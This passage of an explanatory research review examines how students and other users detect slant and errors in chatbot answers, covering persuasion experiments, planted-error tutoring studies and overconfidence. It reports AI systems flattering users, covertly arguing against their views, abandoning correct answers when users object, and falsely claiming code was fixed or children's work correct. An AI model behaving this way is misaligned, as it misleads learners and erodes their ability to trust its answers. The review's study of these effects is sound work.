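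The effects of flattery on opinions are less clear. Naveed and Fain cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, and found no sign that they strengthened those beliefs, even when the model was instructed to do so. In the discussions Naveed and Fain studied, confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 points out of 5, with no significant difference between the versions of the chatbot. Talking through a subject may be enough to make people more confident, whether or not the chatbot flatters them.

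### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and presented people directly with a political topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

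Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument.

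This is strong evidence against the idea that a slanted chatbot steadily changes its users' views without their knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what happens when users do discuss economic policy with the chatbot, because the subject may rarely have come up in eight weeks of recipes, emails and homework. The effect may be small because the chatbot made few covert arguments, because those arguments were weak, or both.

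Discussing a political question with a model can shift people's opinions considerably, and some of the change can last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations with written messages on British political issues. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points more than a written message did, an advantage of 41%, which implies shifts of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

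### From these experiments to student essays

Few people took part in these experiments as students, and none was writing for a mark, so the exact rates probably don't apply to coursework. Fisher's 54% and the three quarters in Williams-Ceci's experiments also depend on how strongly the researchers slanted the models, which were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A student using a current chatbot would probably meet a milder slant, which would influence her less but be harder to see. She might also have a reading list, a lecturer who knows the subject, and instructions to discuss both sides, which would help her notice missing counterarguments.

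The situation in which people were influenced does resemble the way students use AI. In the opinion task, 81% of Fisher's participants began by asking what the topic was, much as most British undergraduates ask AI to explain a concept. Even among people who said they knew nothing about the topic beforehand, the right-leaning model reduced support in both parties for the policies that liberals favour. The main reason to expect an effect as small as the one Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found is that the topic may not come up. That reason doesn't apply to a student writing an essay, who spends hours asking about the topic and writing on it.

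A student can also keep her opinion of rent control and still hand in an essay with four arguments for it and one against, because those were the arguments the model gave her. An attitude survey would show no influence on her, but a marker who knew the subject would see it in the essay.

How much a student writes herself before turning to a model may also matter. Naaman uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, according to Science News. Results from Röttger and colleagues partly support this habit. When a model wrote a paragraph from only the writer's rating, it distorted readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points across twenty scales. Giving the model bullet points barely reduced the distortion, to 10.2 points, but giving it the writer's full paragraph reduced it to between 4.8 and 6.0 points, depending on whether the model had to rewrite or improve the paragraph. A student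 who asks for an explanation because she doesn't yet understand the subject can't supply such a paragraph.

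## Factual errors: what learners catch while studying

Li and colleagues found that most learners struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors, even when given a textbook. Factual errors should be easier to catch than slant because students can look them up, for example by checking a chatbot's formula for standard deviation in a statistics textbook.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

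The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in a learning environment similar to Coursera's. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they liked. Each chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus by using it.

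Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those with an error-free chatbot got 60% to 66%. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

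The 15% counts only reports, and some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it. If everyone who noticed an error went on to do as well as the error-free group, and everyone who missed it got the problem wrong, the practice results would put the share who noticed at roughly 38% to 50% (25–30% divided by 60–66%). The real share who noticed and recovered is probably smaller, because some learners who missed the error will have got the problem right anyway. Unreported noticing could therefore explain part of the low figure, but most learners probably didn't correct the error without reporting it. The calculation leaves out people who sensed that a reply was wrong but couldn't work out what was right.

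People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. The non-native speakers may sometimes have blamed their own English when a reply made no sense. The errors hurt practice results most among women and people who knew little statistics beforehand. Missing an error is therefore partly separate from being harmed by it. A learner may miss an error and still solve the problem from the textbook, or notice it without knowing the correct answer.

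Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That is efficient for someone who knows the subject, but a wrong reply is less likely to conflict with what a beginner knows. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. They may have been better at spotting errors or just more willing to report a reply as wrong.

### Feedback that was wrong every time

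*When LLMs Hallucinate*, a study by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues from the same 2025 conference, Learning @ Scale, seems to point the other way. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on twelve maths problems in a tutoring system. One group got accurate feedback written by a language model, one got feedback with errors in half of the texts, one got feedback with errors in all of them, and one got no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured learning by the rise in their scores.

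Learners whose feedback was always wrong still learned significantly more than those who got no feedback. They also spent more time on the problems and were more confused. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those who knew more maths beforehand were better at recognising faulty feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that noticing the errors led learners to spend longer on the feedback and think harder about the mathematics.

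The repeated questions can't explain the advantage over the group without feedback, because that group also saw the questions twice. Some of the learning may have come from the correct parts of feedback that had an error in it. A text that explains the right method but contains an arithmetic mistake can still teach the method.

The abstract contradicts itself on whether learners found faulty feedback useful. According to one sentence, the group with constant errors rated its feedback as more useful than the groups with fewer errors did. According to a later one, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The second claim fits better with the accuracy ratings and with the paper's conclusion, which contrasts the ratings with the learning gains. The first may be a mistake, but neither claim is safe to rely on.

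The abstract reports significant learning gains for learners with no errors in their feedback and for those with constant errors, but not for those with errors in half of it. This may be due to chance, since each group had only about 63 people. Another possible explanation is that learners can discount a source that is always wrong but don't know what to do with one that is wrong half the time.

### How both results can hold

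Error rate is probably a large part of the explanation. If a learner has a 15% chance of spotting each error, as in the statistics study, and these chances are independent, the probability of spotting at least one of n errors is 1 − 0.85ⁿ.

| Errors encountered | Chance of spotting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 6 | 62% |
| 12 | 86% |

Learners who were poor at catching individual errors could therefore still find out that the feedback was unreliable. Once they had caught one error, they would probably read the rest more suspiciously and be more likely to catch others. Steinbach and colleagues asked learners to judge the feedback's accuracy, and a learner can give a low rating without being able to point to most of the mistakes. In the statistics study, by contrast, learners using the report button had to object to a particular reply.

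Learners in the maths study could often check an answer by working through the problem again, but someone who asks a chatbot what a confidence interval means cannot check the reply that way. Prior knowledge helped learners recognise faulty feedback in the maths study and limited the damage from errors in the statistics study.

The errors may also have differed in how obvious they were. Li and colleagues designed theirs to fit the topic, while Steinbach and colleagues used hallucinations in model-written feedback, some of which may have been glaring. Neither abstract names the language model. Measuring how much each difference matters would require varying the error rate and the kind of error within a single subject.

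### Visible and silent errors

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) shows how much errors can differ in visibility. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course in Munich took a mock exam and got feedback from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had been given the lecturers' solutions. The researchers checked all 2,389 feedback texts and found errors in 167 (7%), or between two and three such texts per student.

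Some errors were easy to spot. Ten students correctly wrote that an extra euro of household income was associated with an extra 0.3021 euros of holiday spending, but the model marked this wrong and gave 30 cents as the right figure. Feedback on a question about owning dogs and cats mentioned birds and fish. Errors like these can annoy students or waste their time, though an unsure student might still conclude that 0.3021 euros was wrong.

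Other errors, in the researchers' words, "silently" introduce wrong concepts. One exam question involved a variable that was 1 if a household had children and 0 if it didn't. Its coefficient in a regression is the difference between households with and without children. In 30 texts, the model treated the variable as the number of children, which would make the coefficient the effect of each additional child. That explanation reads like a textbook, and it would be right if the variable did count children. To catch the error, a student has to remember how the exam defined the variable and know why that matters.

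Errors appeared in 11% of the feedback texts about wrong answers and in under 3% of those about right answers. Students who answered incorrectly were therefore more likely to get feedback with errors, although they needed good feedback most and were in a poor position to dispute the explanation.

Herklotz and colleagues sorted the errors by their likely effect but didn't test whether students noticed them. In a survey, 93% of respondents who had used the system called the feedback useful. Since most of the feedback was sound, they could have said this whether they noticed every error or none.

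A power engineering course at Georgia Tech provides some evidence that students catch errors more easily when the errors are easy to see. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe exam questions in which students had to find, explain and correct the errors in ChatGPT's solutions. The autumn 2023 solution, generated by GPT-4, contained nearly a dozen significant errors, some of them crude, such as a value that was a thousand times too large. Of 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors.

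In spring 2025, the solution came from o1 and contained three errors. Only 11 of 30 students found all three, and 7 found none. The class made 50 of the 90 possible identifications, or 56%, although everyone knew the solution contained at least one error.

o1's most important error was a bad plan carried out competently. The task was to choose electrical components that would minimize the worst mismatch over a range of loads. The model chose values that made the mismatch zero at both ends of the range but 48 units in the middle. Moving the two zero points inside the range would have cut the worst case to 24. A student who checked the arithmetic step by step would have found most of it correct. According to Talkington and Molzahn, one student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and then didn't know how to proceed.

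The two years involved different classes and circuits, and finding "nearly all" of a dozen errors is a looser standard than finding all three. The comparison still suggests an unwelcome possibility, which is that a better model makes fewer errors but leaves the ones that are hard to see. (OpenAI's o3, released at the end of that semester, got both problems essentially right, so a further improvement removed these particular errors altogether.)

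Finding an error is also easier than fixing it. In 2023, 18 of the 28 students failed to give a fully correct solution, even though most had found nearly all the errors.

Programming students have an unusual advantage in catching errors because a computer often rejects faulty code, but beginners may not be able to use the warning. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* describes a student in a 2025 study who had an error message they couldn't understand after a chatbot had told them the error was fixed. In another conversation from the same study, the chatbot finally said that a faulty code sample had no faults, so the exercise had no solution. The student could tell that something was wrong but not whether the fault lay with the code, the exercise or the chatbot.

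A tutor can also mislead by failing to point out a mistake. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) studied young learners using a children's programming language. Of the classroom cases the researchers classified, 555 involved an existing mistake, and the Gemini tutor missed it in 371 of them. In one case it approved a child's work, saying the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't, so the child had no false explanation to question.

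In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners were better at detecting errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot was less wordy. A reader can in principle find a fallacy from the text alone, and a shorter reply leaves less text to check. The abstract reports no such benefit for other errors, and learners with the shorter replies didn't turn to other resources more often.

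### Wrong answers copied and corrected

A record of learners' work can show what they do with a reply, which a report button does not measure. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded the work of 318 university students who were new to the subject they studied. Of these, 237 took a short course in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, and 81 took one in Python. Two thirds of each group could use GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, until the final exam.

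In the game theory assignment, students filled in blanks, so the researchers could compare what a student wrote in a blank before asking the model, what the model suggested and what the student wrote afterwards. This measures unprompted behaviour, because students did not have to press a button or answer a question about errors.

Of the 158 game theory students with access to the model, 33 didn't use it on the assignment, 47 mostly copied its answers, 47 mostly tried the problems first, and 7 stood out for checking its replies. The remaining 24, or 15%, replaced a wrong suggestion with a right answer. The similarity to the figure in the statistics study is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of errors rather than students. The 15% also doesn't measure how often students caught the model's errors, since some may never have received a wrong suggestion. The Python course had no group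 of students who corrected the model, as GPT-4o got nearly all of that assignment right.

Students corrected the model's wrong answers most often on easy questions and much less often on medium and hard ones. Even on easy questions, most corrections matched a right answer that the model gave later. Some of these students may have found the mistake and asked again, but others may have asked twice and kept the second answer. On hard questions, students hardly ever corrected an error by themselves.

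Students also left right answers unused more often on medium and hard questions than on easy ones. If they had only become more trusting as the questions got harder, they would have rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. Instead they corrected fewer wrong answers and passed up more right ones, which suggests that they became worse at telling the two apart. (Leaving an answer unused isn't quite the same as judging it wrong, and a student may just have run out of time.)

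The share of students who copied an answer directly from the model rose from about a third on the first game theory problem to more than 80% on the last. The assignment lasted 20 minutes, which most students found too short, and the study paid bonuses that depended partly on speed. Students with a deadline face similar incentives, but those with more time might copy less.

Using the model could also lead students to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yi and colleagues describe a student who had filled in the correct answer, asked the model, and changed the answer to match its incorrect suggestion. A study that only tests whether students spot flaws in what they are shown would miss this kind of harm.

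Students who tried problems first, checked the model's replies or corrected errors generally did better in the exam, which everyone took without the model. But they were also better prepared. In game theory, students were 16 percentage points more likely to work in one of these ways for each step up a three-level scale of prior knowledge, and 17 points more likely for each step up in university ranking. The researchers randomized access to the model but not how students used it, so the study doesn't show that checking answers caused the better results.

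Yi and colleagues also gave the assignments to newer models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, which were more accurate on the medium and hard game theory questions. A student using one of these models would see fewer errors, but most of the remaining errors would be on the harder questions, where students corrected GPT-4o least often.

### What students find when asked

In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested whether 148 final-year medical students at Imperial College London could tell when GPT-3.5 was wrong. In January 2024, the students saw the model's answers to ten multiple-choice questions from earlier final exams. Five of the answers were wrong. Students judged whether each answer was correct and explained what information they based their decision on.

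In the paper, 61% of judgments were correct on the median question. Averaged across questions, students rejected 71% of the wrong answers and 43% of the right ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7 and a criterion (c) of about −0.2. Students could tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent, but they also rejected right answers fairly readily. The share who responded fell from 98% on one question to 59% on another, so the later figures may come from the more confident or more diligent students.

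In a multiple-choice test, judging the model's answer is almost the same task as answering the question, because a student who doesn't know the diagnosis has little to compare the model's choice with. Waldock and colleagues therefore treat medical knowledge as a precondition for evaluating AI answers, and they note that the students still had about eight weeks of revision before their exams.

Programmers seem more likely to accept incorrect output than to reject correct output. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, who were not a student sample, on assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at a given point in a program. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

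The table compares these results with those of the engineering students Deutsch and Oca tested on physics solutions. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from averaged or pooled percentages.

| Study | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldock and colleagues: medical students, GPT-3.5 | 71% | 43% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges*: programmers | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
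| Deutsch and Oca: engineering students, GPT-5.1 | 92% | 21% | 2.2 | −0.3 |

The engineering students did far better than the medical students, although they were judging a much newer model. Their test included only two wrong solutions, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.1's errors are easier to see in general.

All three tests made students choose between right and wrong, which left out a sensible third response, that they couldn't tell. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) had trainee physics teachers attempt a problem about the electric field of a charged rod and then evaluate AI solutions to it. The solutions were correct, but no student accepted one after a first reading. Those who had solved the problem at least in part could check the physics and the mathematics. Others didn't accept the solutions because they couldn't follow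 the derivation. On a right-or-wrong test, their responses might have been counted as false alarms, even though these students had correctly recognised that they couldn't tell.

Not all students are so careful with unfamiliar material. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), 102 first- and second-year students rated answers from an early version of ChatGPT alongside a sample solution. They rated the sample solution most accurate on the easy and medium questions. On the hardest question, about fluid dynamics, which most of them hadn't studied, they rated one of ChatGPT's answers just as highly. The trainee teachers may have been more careful because trying the problem themselves first had shown them how much they didn't know.

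Many errors in medical answers can't be found by looking up a fact. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which more than 64% of the hallucinations came from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. A student could confirm every fact in such an answer and still accept a wrong conclusion. According to the review, users are especially likely to accept fluent errors when they lack expertise or time.

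A trial at the University of Wollongong shows how often law students can encounter chatbot errors, but not how often they notice them. In 2023, criminal law students practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that had been given model answers. When they worked on problem scenarios, 40% to 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of inaccurate or misleading feedback, compared with 6% to 27% for simple short-answer questions, according to the university's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*. Sometimes the chatbot endorsed a wrong answer and then gave the right one. An attentive student could notice the contradiction, but would still need to know some law to tell which answer was right.

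Students who judged prepared answers caught 71% to 92% of the errors, whereas learners with the statistics chatbot reported about 15%. This gap may reflect differences in knowledge as well as whether students were asked to check, since the medical students were close to qualifying and the statistics learners were studying introductory material. The Georgia Tech students knew that o1's solution was wrong and still found only 56% of the errors, so being told to look isn't always enough. To separate the habit of checking from the ability to check, researchers would need to give two groups of beginners the same planted errors, letting one group study as usual and asking the other after each reply whether it was right.

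## Why students are surer than they should be

A student who trusts herself to notice a bad answer has little reason to check one that looks good, so overconfidence can make her miss more flaws.

### What students say about themselves

Most students know from experience that AI makes mistakes. The Policy Institute at King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) covers 1,000 British university students, 899 of whom used AI. Of these users, 85% had found problems in AI output, most commonly factual errors (37%), made-up sources, quotes or statistics (31%) and missing nuance or context (30%). Only 43% usually or always checked output before using it, and 19% rarely or never did, so at least four in ten had found problems but didn't usually check. Bias wasn't on the list of problems, so the survey can't show how many students had noticed a slanted answer.

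In the Digital Education Council's survey, 45% of students rated themselves as evaluating AI output systematically or better. On a broader question, 44% said they use AI tools effectively, which included evaluating output critically, and another 9% claimed a strong technical understanding. Only 37% of teachers placed themselves in the equivalent two groups. The Council calls this an "AI Literacy Assessment" and converts the answers into competency levels, but a student reaches the top level just by choosing the top statement.

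School pupils have mixed views of their own skill. According to Rayo's *One in three secondary pupils say they struggle to spot AI content*, 63% of pupils in London were confident about spotting AI misinformation. The pupils in the headline say they struggle with a different skill, recognising that content is AI-generated. A student can know that ChatGPT wrote an answer and still not see that it is wrong.

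### Self-ratings and actual results

Researchers have to compare self-ratings with performance to learn whether they are accurate. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, using American adults, not a student sample. In the first experiment, 246 people with an average age of 40 worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult GPT-4o at least once per problem. On average, they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5 right.

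Participants also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. A second experiment repeated the test with 245 people using AI and 207 working without it, and offered them a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately. The table shows the correlations for AI users, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

| Self-rated AI literacy | Actual score | Overestimation of score | Average confidence |
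|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | −0.06 / −0.04 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.21 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.14 |
| Practical application | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.22 |

People who rated their AI literacy highly were more confident but scored hardly any better. This was true even of critical appraisal, the part of AI literacy closest to spotting bad answers. The first column shows that self-ratings were almost useless for predicting who would get good results with AI. It doesn't show whether the self-ratings were wrong, because the logic problems didn't test AI knowledge. Scores also varied little between AI users, which tends to weaken any correlation.

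Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, overstates the link between AI literacy and overconfidence in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, and only technical understanding had one that large in both experiments. People who tend to rate themselves highly will do so on both measures, whatever they know about AI.

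The second experiment also casts doubt on whether AI caused the overestimation. People with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, and people without it by 3.9. AI raised scores and estimates by nearly the same amount. The first experiment suggested a larger bias with AI, but it compared its participants with people from an earlier study.

However, AI users were more confident in their wrong answers, averaging 83 out of 100, compared with 73 for people working alone. Confidence was about equally poor at separating right answers from wrong ones in both groups, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.62 and 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A student who rechecks only the answers she is less than 80% sure of would probably recheck fewer of her mistakes when using AI.

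Weak performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the original 1999 study, cited in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), the bottom quarter of students put themselves at the 62nd percentile on average. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappears when people use AI. In their first experiment, the lowest-scoring group did overestimate by more than the highest-scoring group (4.5 points compared with 1.7), but a low score can also come from bad luck. After allowing for this, they found no sign that weaker AI users judged themselves less accurately. One likely reason is that scores bunched around GPT-4o's own average of 13.65, so they depended less on the person's skill.

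### Fluent answers and long explanations

When a text is hard to follow, readers slow down and may start to doubt it or their own understanding. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers remove many of these signs of difficulty and so encourage people, especially novices, to accept answers without checking them. Models don't reliably write worse when they are wrong, so fluency is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.

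*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, measured how much people can learn from a model's explanations. The 301 participants were American adults with a median age of 34. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers had the model choose an answer and then explain it, so wrong answers came with fluent arguments as well as right ones.

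With ordinary explanations, people's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.59 to 0.60 for all three models, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities distinguished them much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Other responses gave no explanation, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident after long explanations and least confident after the bare statements. But the extra text didn't help them judge whether the answers were correct. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements.

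Participants were considerably less confident after reading a plain admission of doubt, "I am not sure", than after reading "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' confidence tracked the model's accuracy better, but they did not answer the multiple-choice questions correctly any more often.

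The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. Participants would probably have been less overconfident about a typical set of answers from a current model. They also had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A student who asks a model to explain an unfamiliar concept similarly has little knowledge with which to judge the explanation.

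### Does a tentative tone help?

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, studied tone in medical advice. They showed 115 adults, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The researchers judged ten pieces of advice accurate and five inaccurate, but did not have a clinician check them. Eight were meant to sound confident and seven tentative.

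Depending on the piece of advice, between 11% and 36% of participants judged inaccurate advice to be accurate. On average, 58% rejected the inaccurate advice and 14% rejected the accurate advice. If neutral ratings count as not rejecting the advice, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.3 and the criterion (c) is about 0.45. These adults could tell good advice from bad fairly well but were reluctant to call advice inaccurate.

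Participants also rated how confident the chatbot sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages across exchanges show almost no effect of tone.

| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The chatbot sounded more confident to people when it was right, whichever wording it used. They may have judged its confidence partly by whether they believed its advice. If so, when a student says she believed an answer because it sounded confident, it may have sounded confident because she believed it.

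Of the five pieces of inaccurate advice, the one accepted by the most people was that a headache with visual disturbance was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The one accepted by the fewest was to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". This may be because a sweeping claim gives the reader something definite to reject, while a hedged one can pass as careful. But five items are too few to establish this, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. The researchers also didn't check whether readers found the tentative versions tentative, and "probably just eye strain" sounds more reassuring than unsure. Still, Steyvers's results are consistent with the idea that students take more notice of "I am not sure" than of "probably".

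### Checking what looks odd

Most of the signs students say they look for are signs of a clumsy answer. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked their 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Seven didn't respond, two said they couldn't identify them, and the rest gave 96 usable comments. Of these comments, 54% described judging an answer by how it looks, and 46% mentioned some kind of verification. These are shares of comments, so they don't show how many students verify answers or how often.

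Nearly half of the comments about appearance mentioned answers that were illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Almost a fifth mentioned answers that were irrelevant, too general, too long or too detailed. One student was suspicious of "using big words to make it seem intelligent". Others noticed missing sources or odd behaviour, such as repetition, losing track of a long chat or agreeing with everything the user said.

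An answer usually looks illogical or unexpected because it conflicts with something the student already believes. Such conflicts also prompted some of Li's learners to check a reply. A student who checks only answers that conflict with her beliefs will tend to miss bias that favours her own view, and she will flag correct answers as wrong when her own belief is mistaken.

The students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's study mostly reported hallucinations in programming and other technical subjects, where they knew what to expect or could test the result. The researchers contrast this with a study by Zhou and colleagues, in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44% in complex cases. Students may judge their own skill from their experience with familiar subjects and then rely on that judgment in unfamiliar ones.

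An answer's length is a poor guide to its accuracy. Some of these students distrusted long answers, while Steyvers's participants trusted them more, even though the extra length in that study was unrelated to accuracy. Students can reasonably suspect an answer that cites no source, but a citation is weak evidence that an answer is right until they open the source.

### Nobody counts the misses

Suppose a student reads 100 answers in a term, 10 of them flawed, and catches three. The only bad answers she remembers are the ones she caught. Unless a marker points out one of the other seven, or a program crashes, nothing in her experience suggests that she misses most flawed answers.

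Students may also underestimate the harm errors do because they judge it by the errors they catch. In the King's College survey, 55% of the British students who had found problems said these caused a minor inconvenience at most. A student who catches an error in time usually loses a few minutes. If she loses marks because of an error she never noticed, she may not realize that the error was the reason.

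The errors students notice affect which kinds they think are common. Nearly a quarter of the comments on hallucination problems in Shoufan and Esmaeil's study concerned wrong or invented sources. The researchers think this is because such errors are easy to verify, while flawed reasoning goes unnoticed. A student who has caught several fake references could easily conclude that she is good at catching hallucinations in general.

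Practice without feedback doesn't seem to correct overconfidence. Before starting the logic problems, Fernandes's participants expected to get 16.0 out of 20 right with AI. After all 20 problems, they thought they had got 16.5 right, but their actual score was 13.0. About three quarters of their prompts were exact or near copies of the question. Pasting in a question and reading the reply gives a person few clues about whether the reply is right.

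The Decoder mentions a case study in which medical students who relied only on AI, without human feedback, did worst and felt most confident. One would expect this if feedback matters, but a one-sentence summary in a news report is weak evidence.

### Whose work is it?

Students who get good results with a model may credit themselves with some of its work, which should raise their estimates of what they can do alone. Fernandes's participants showed no such rise. On average, they thought they would solve 11.6 problems without AI, both before and after the session, though they may have remembered their first answer. This was probably an overestimate, since people in the earlier study averaged 9.5 without AI, but they had already made it before the experiment began.

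The same participants thought that GPT-4o alone would have got about 18 right, over 4 more than it did. Their trust in the model therefore seems to explain their overconfidence better than a tendency to credit themselves with its work.

Mistaking a model's help for one's own ability may matter more when people are trying to learn. Fernandes and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students did 48% better in maths with ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a control group in a later exam. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), the students who had practised with unrestricted access did not recognise this decline. They seem to have thought they were learning because they did well with help. The experiment did not test error detection, but a student who wrongly thinks she has learned a topic will also put too much trust in her sense of what looks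 odd.

Ownership may also affect how people judge bias. Celiktutan and colleagues found that people see more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in identical decisions of their own. This suggests that people object more readily to an algorithm than to themselves. It can't mean that they are better at telling biased decisions from fair ones when an algorithm makes them, because the decisions were the same.

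This may also apply to chatbot drafts that students have edited, but that is an inference. The participants had made their decisions themselves, whereas a student who edits a chatbot's draft knows where it came from and might stay suspicious. But if a feeling of ownership is enough to produce the effect, editing could make her more confident that the draft is fair without making it fairer. Researchers could test this by asking students to judge the same paragraph, presented either as a chatbot's answer or as part of their own edited draft.

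### Wrong ideas of how models work

Language models generate each answer instead of retrieving it, so they can get even well-documented facts wrong. Several of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students believed that a model looks answers up in a database. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data" and base their answers on it. If that were true, a model would invent things only when it couldn't find an entry, and its answers on well-covered subjects should be safe. Chatbots that search the web make this mistake easier to make, since they do look things up before writing.

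Other students had a better idea of what causes the errors. When students blamed the way models generate text, over 40% of their comments described models predicting likely words from patterns. In another 20 comments, students blamed the training data, citing gaps in ten and bias in only two. Eleven of the 63 students didn't answer the question, and nine of those who did were unsure.

The paper doesn't report how many students held the database view, or test whether those who did missed more errors. The students were about to finish a degree in computer engineering, so the view is probably at least as common among students in other subjects. But correcting it may not make students more cautious, because in Fernandes's experiments, people who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores slightly more.

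### When asking again helps

In Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey, 70% of the comments about verification described checking against something outside the model, such as lecture slides, a textbook, a trusted website or the result of running the code. The paper cites research by Nahar and colleagues in which people detected hallucinations much better when they had search results. But outside checks work best for individual facts. They can miss code that runs but calculates the wrong thing, or an answer that is slanted even though every point in it is true.

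The other 30% described checking with the same model. Some students asked the question again and compared the answers, on the theory that a model that keeps changing its answer is guessing. This often works for an invented date or reference, because a model with little to go on may invent a different one each time. It fails when the model tends towards one particular wrong answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, and a student asks it twice in separate chats. (The numbers are invented.)

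| When the model is wrong, it gives | Right twice | Same wrong answer twice | Answers differ | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 12 equally likely wrong answers | 16% | 3% | 81% | 84% |
| Always the same wrong answer | 16% | 36% | 48% | 31% |

In the first case, agreement between the two answers raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to 84%. In the second, it lowers the chance to 31%, though the student will probably feel surer. She can't tell from the answers which case she is in. Common misconceptions and misread questions probably fall under the second case. In the Munich statistics course, GPT-4 made the same mistake about the variable for having children in 30 feedback texts.

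Asking again in the same chat is a weaker test, because the model's earlier answer becomes part of the input for the next one, and the model may repeat the error. If the student objects, it may change its answer whether or not she is right, as Naveed and Fain's factual test showed. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the first was wrong. But asking again can help, and it may explain many of the corrections that Yi's students made on easy questions.

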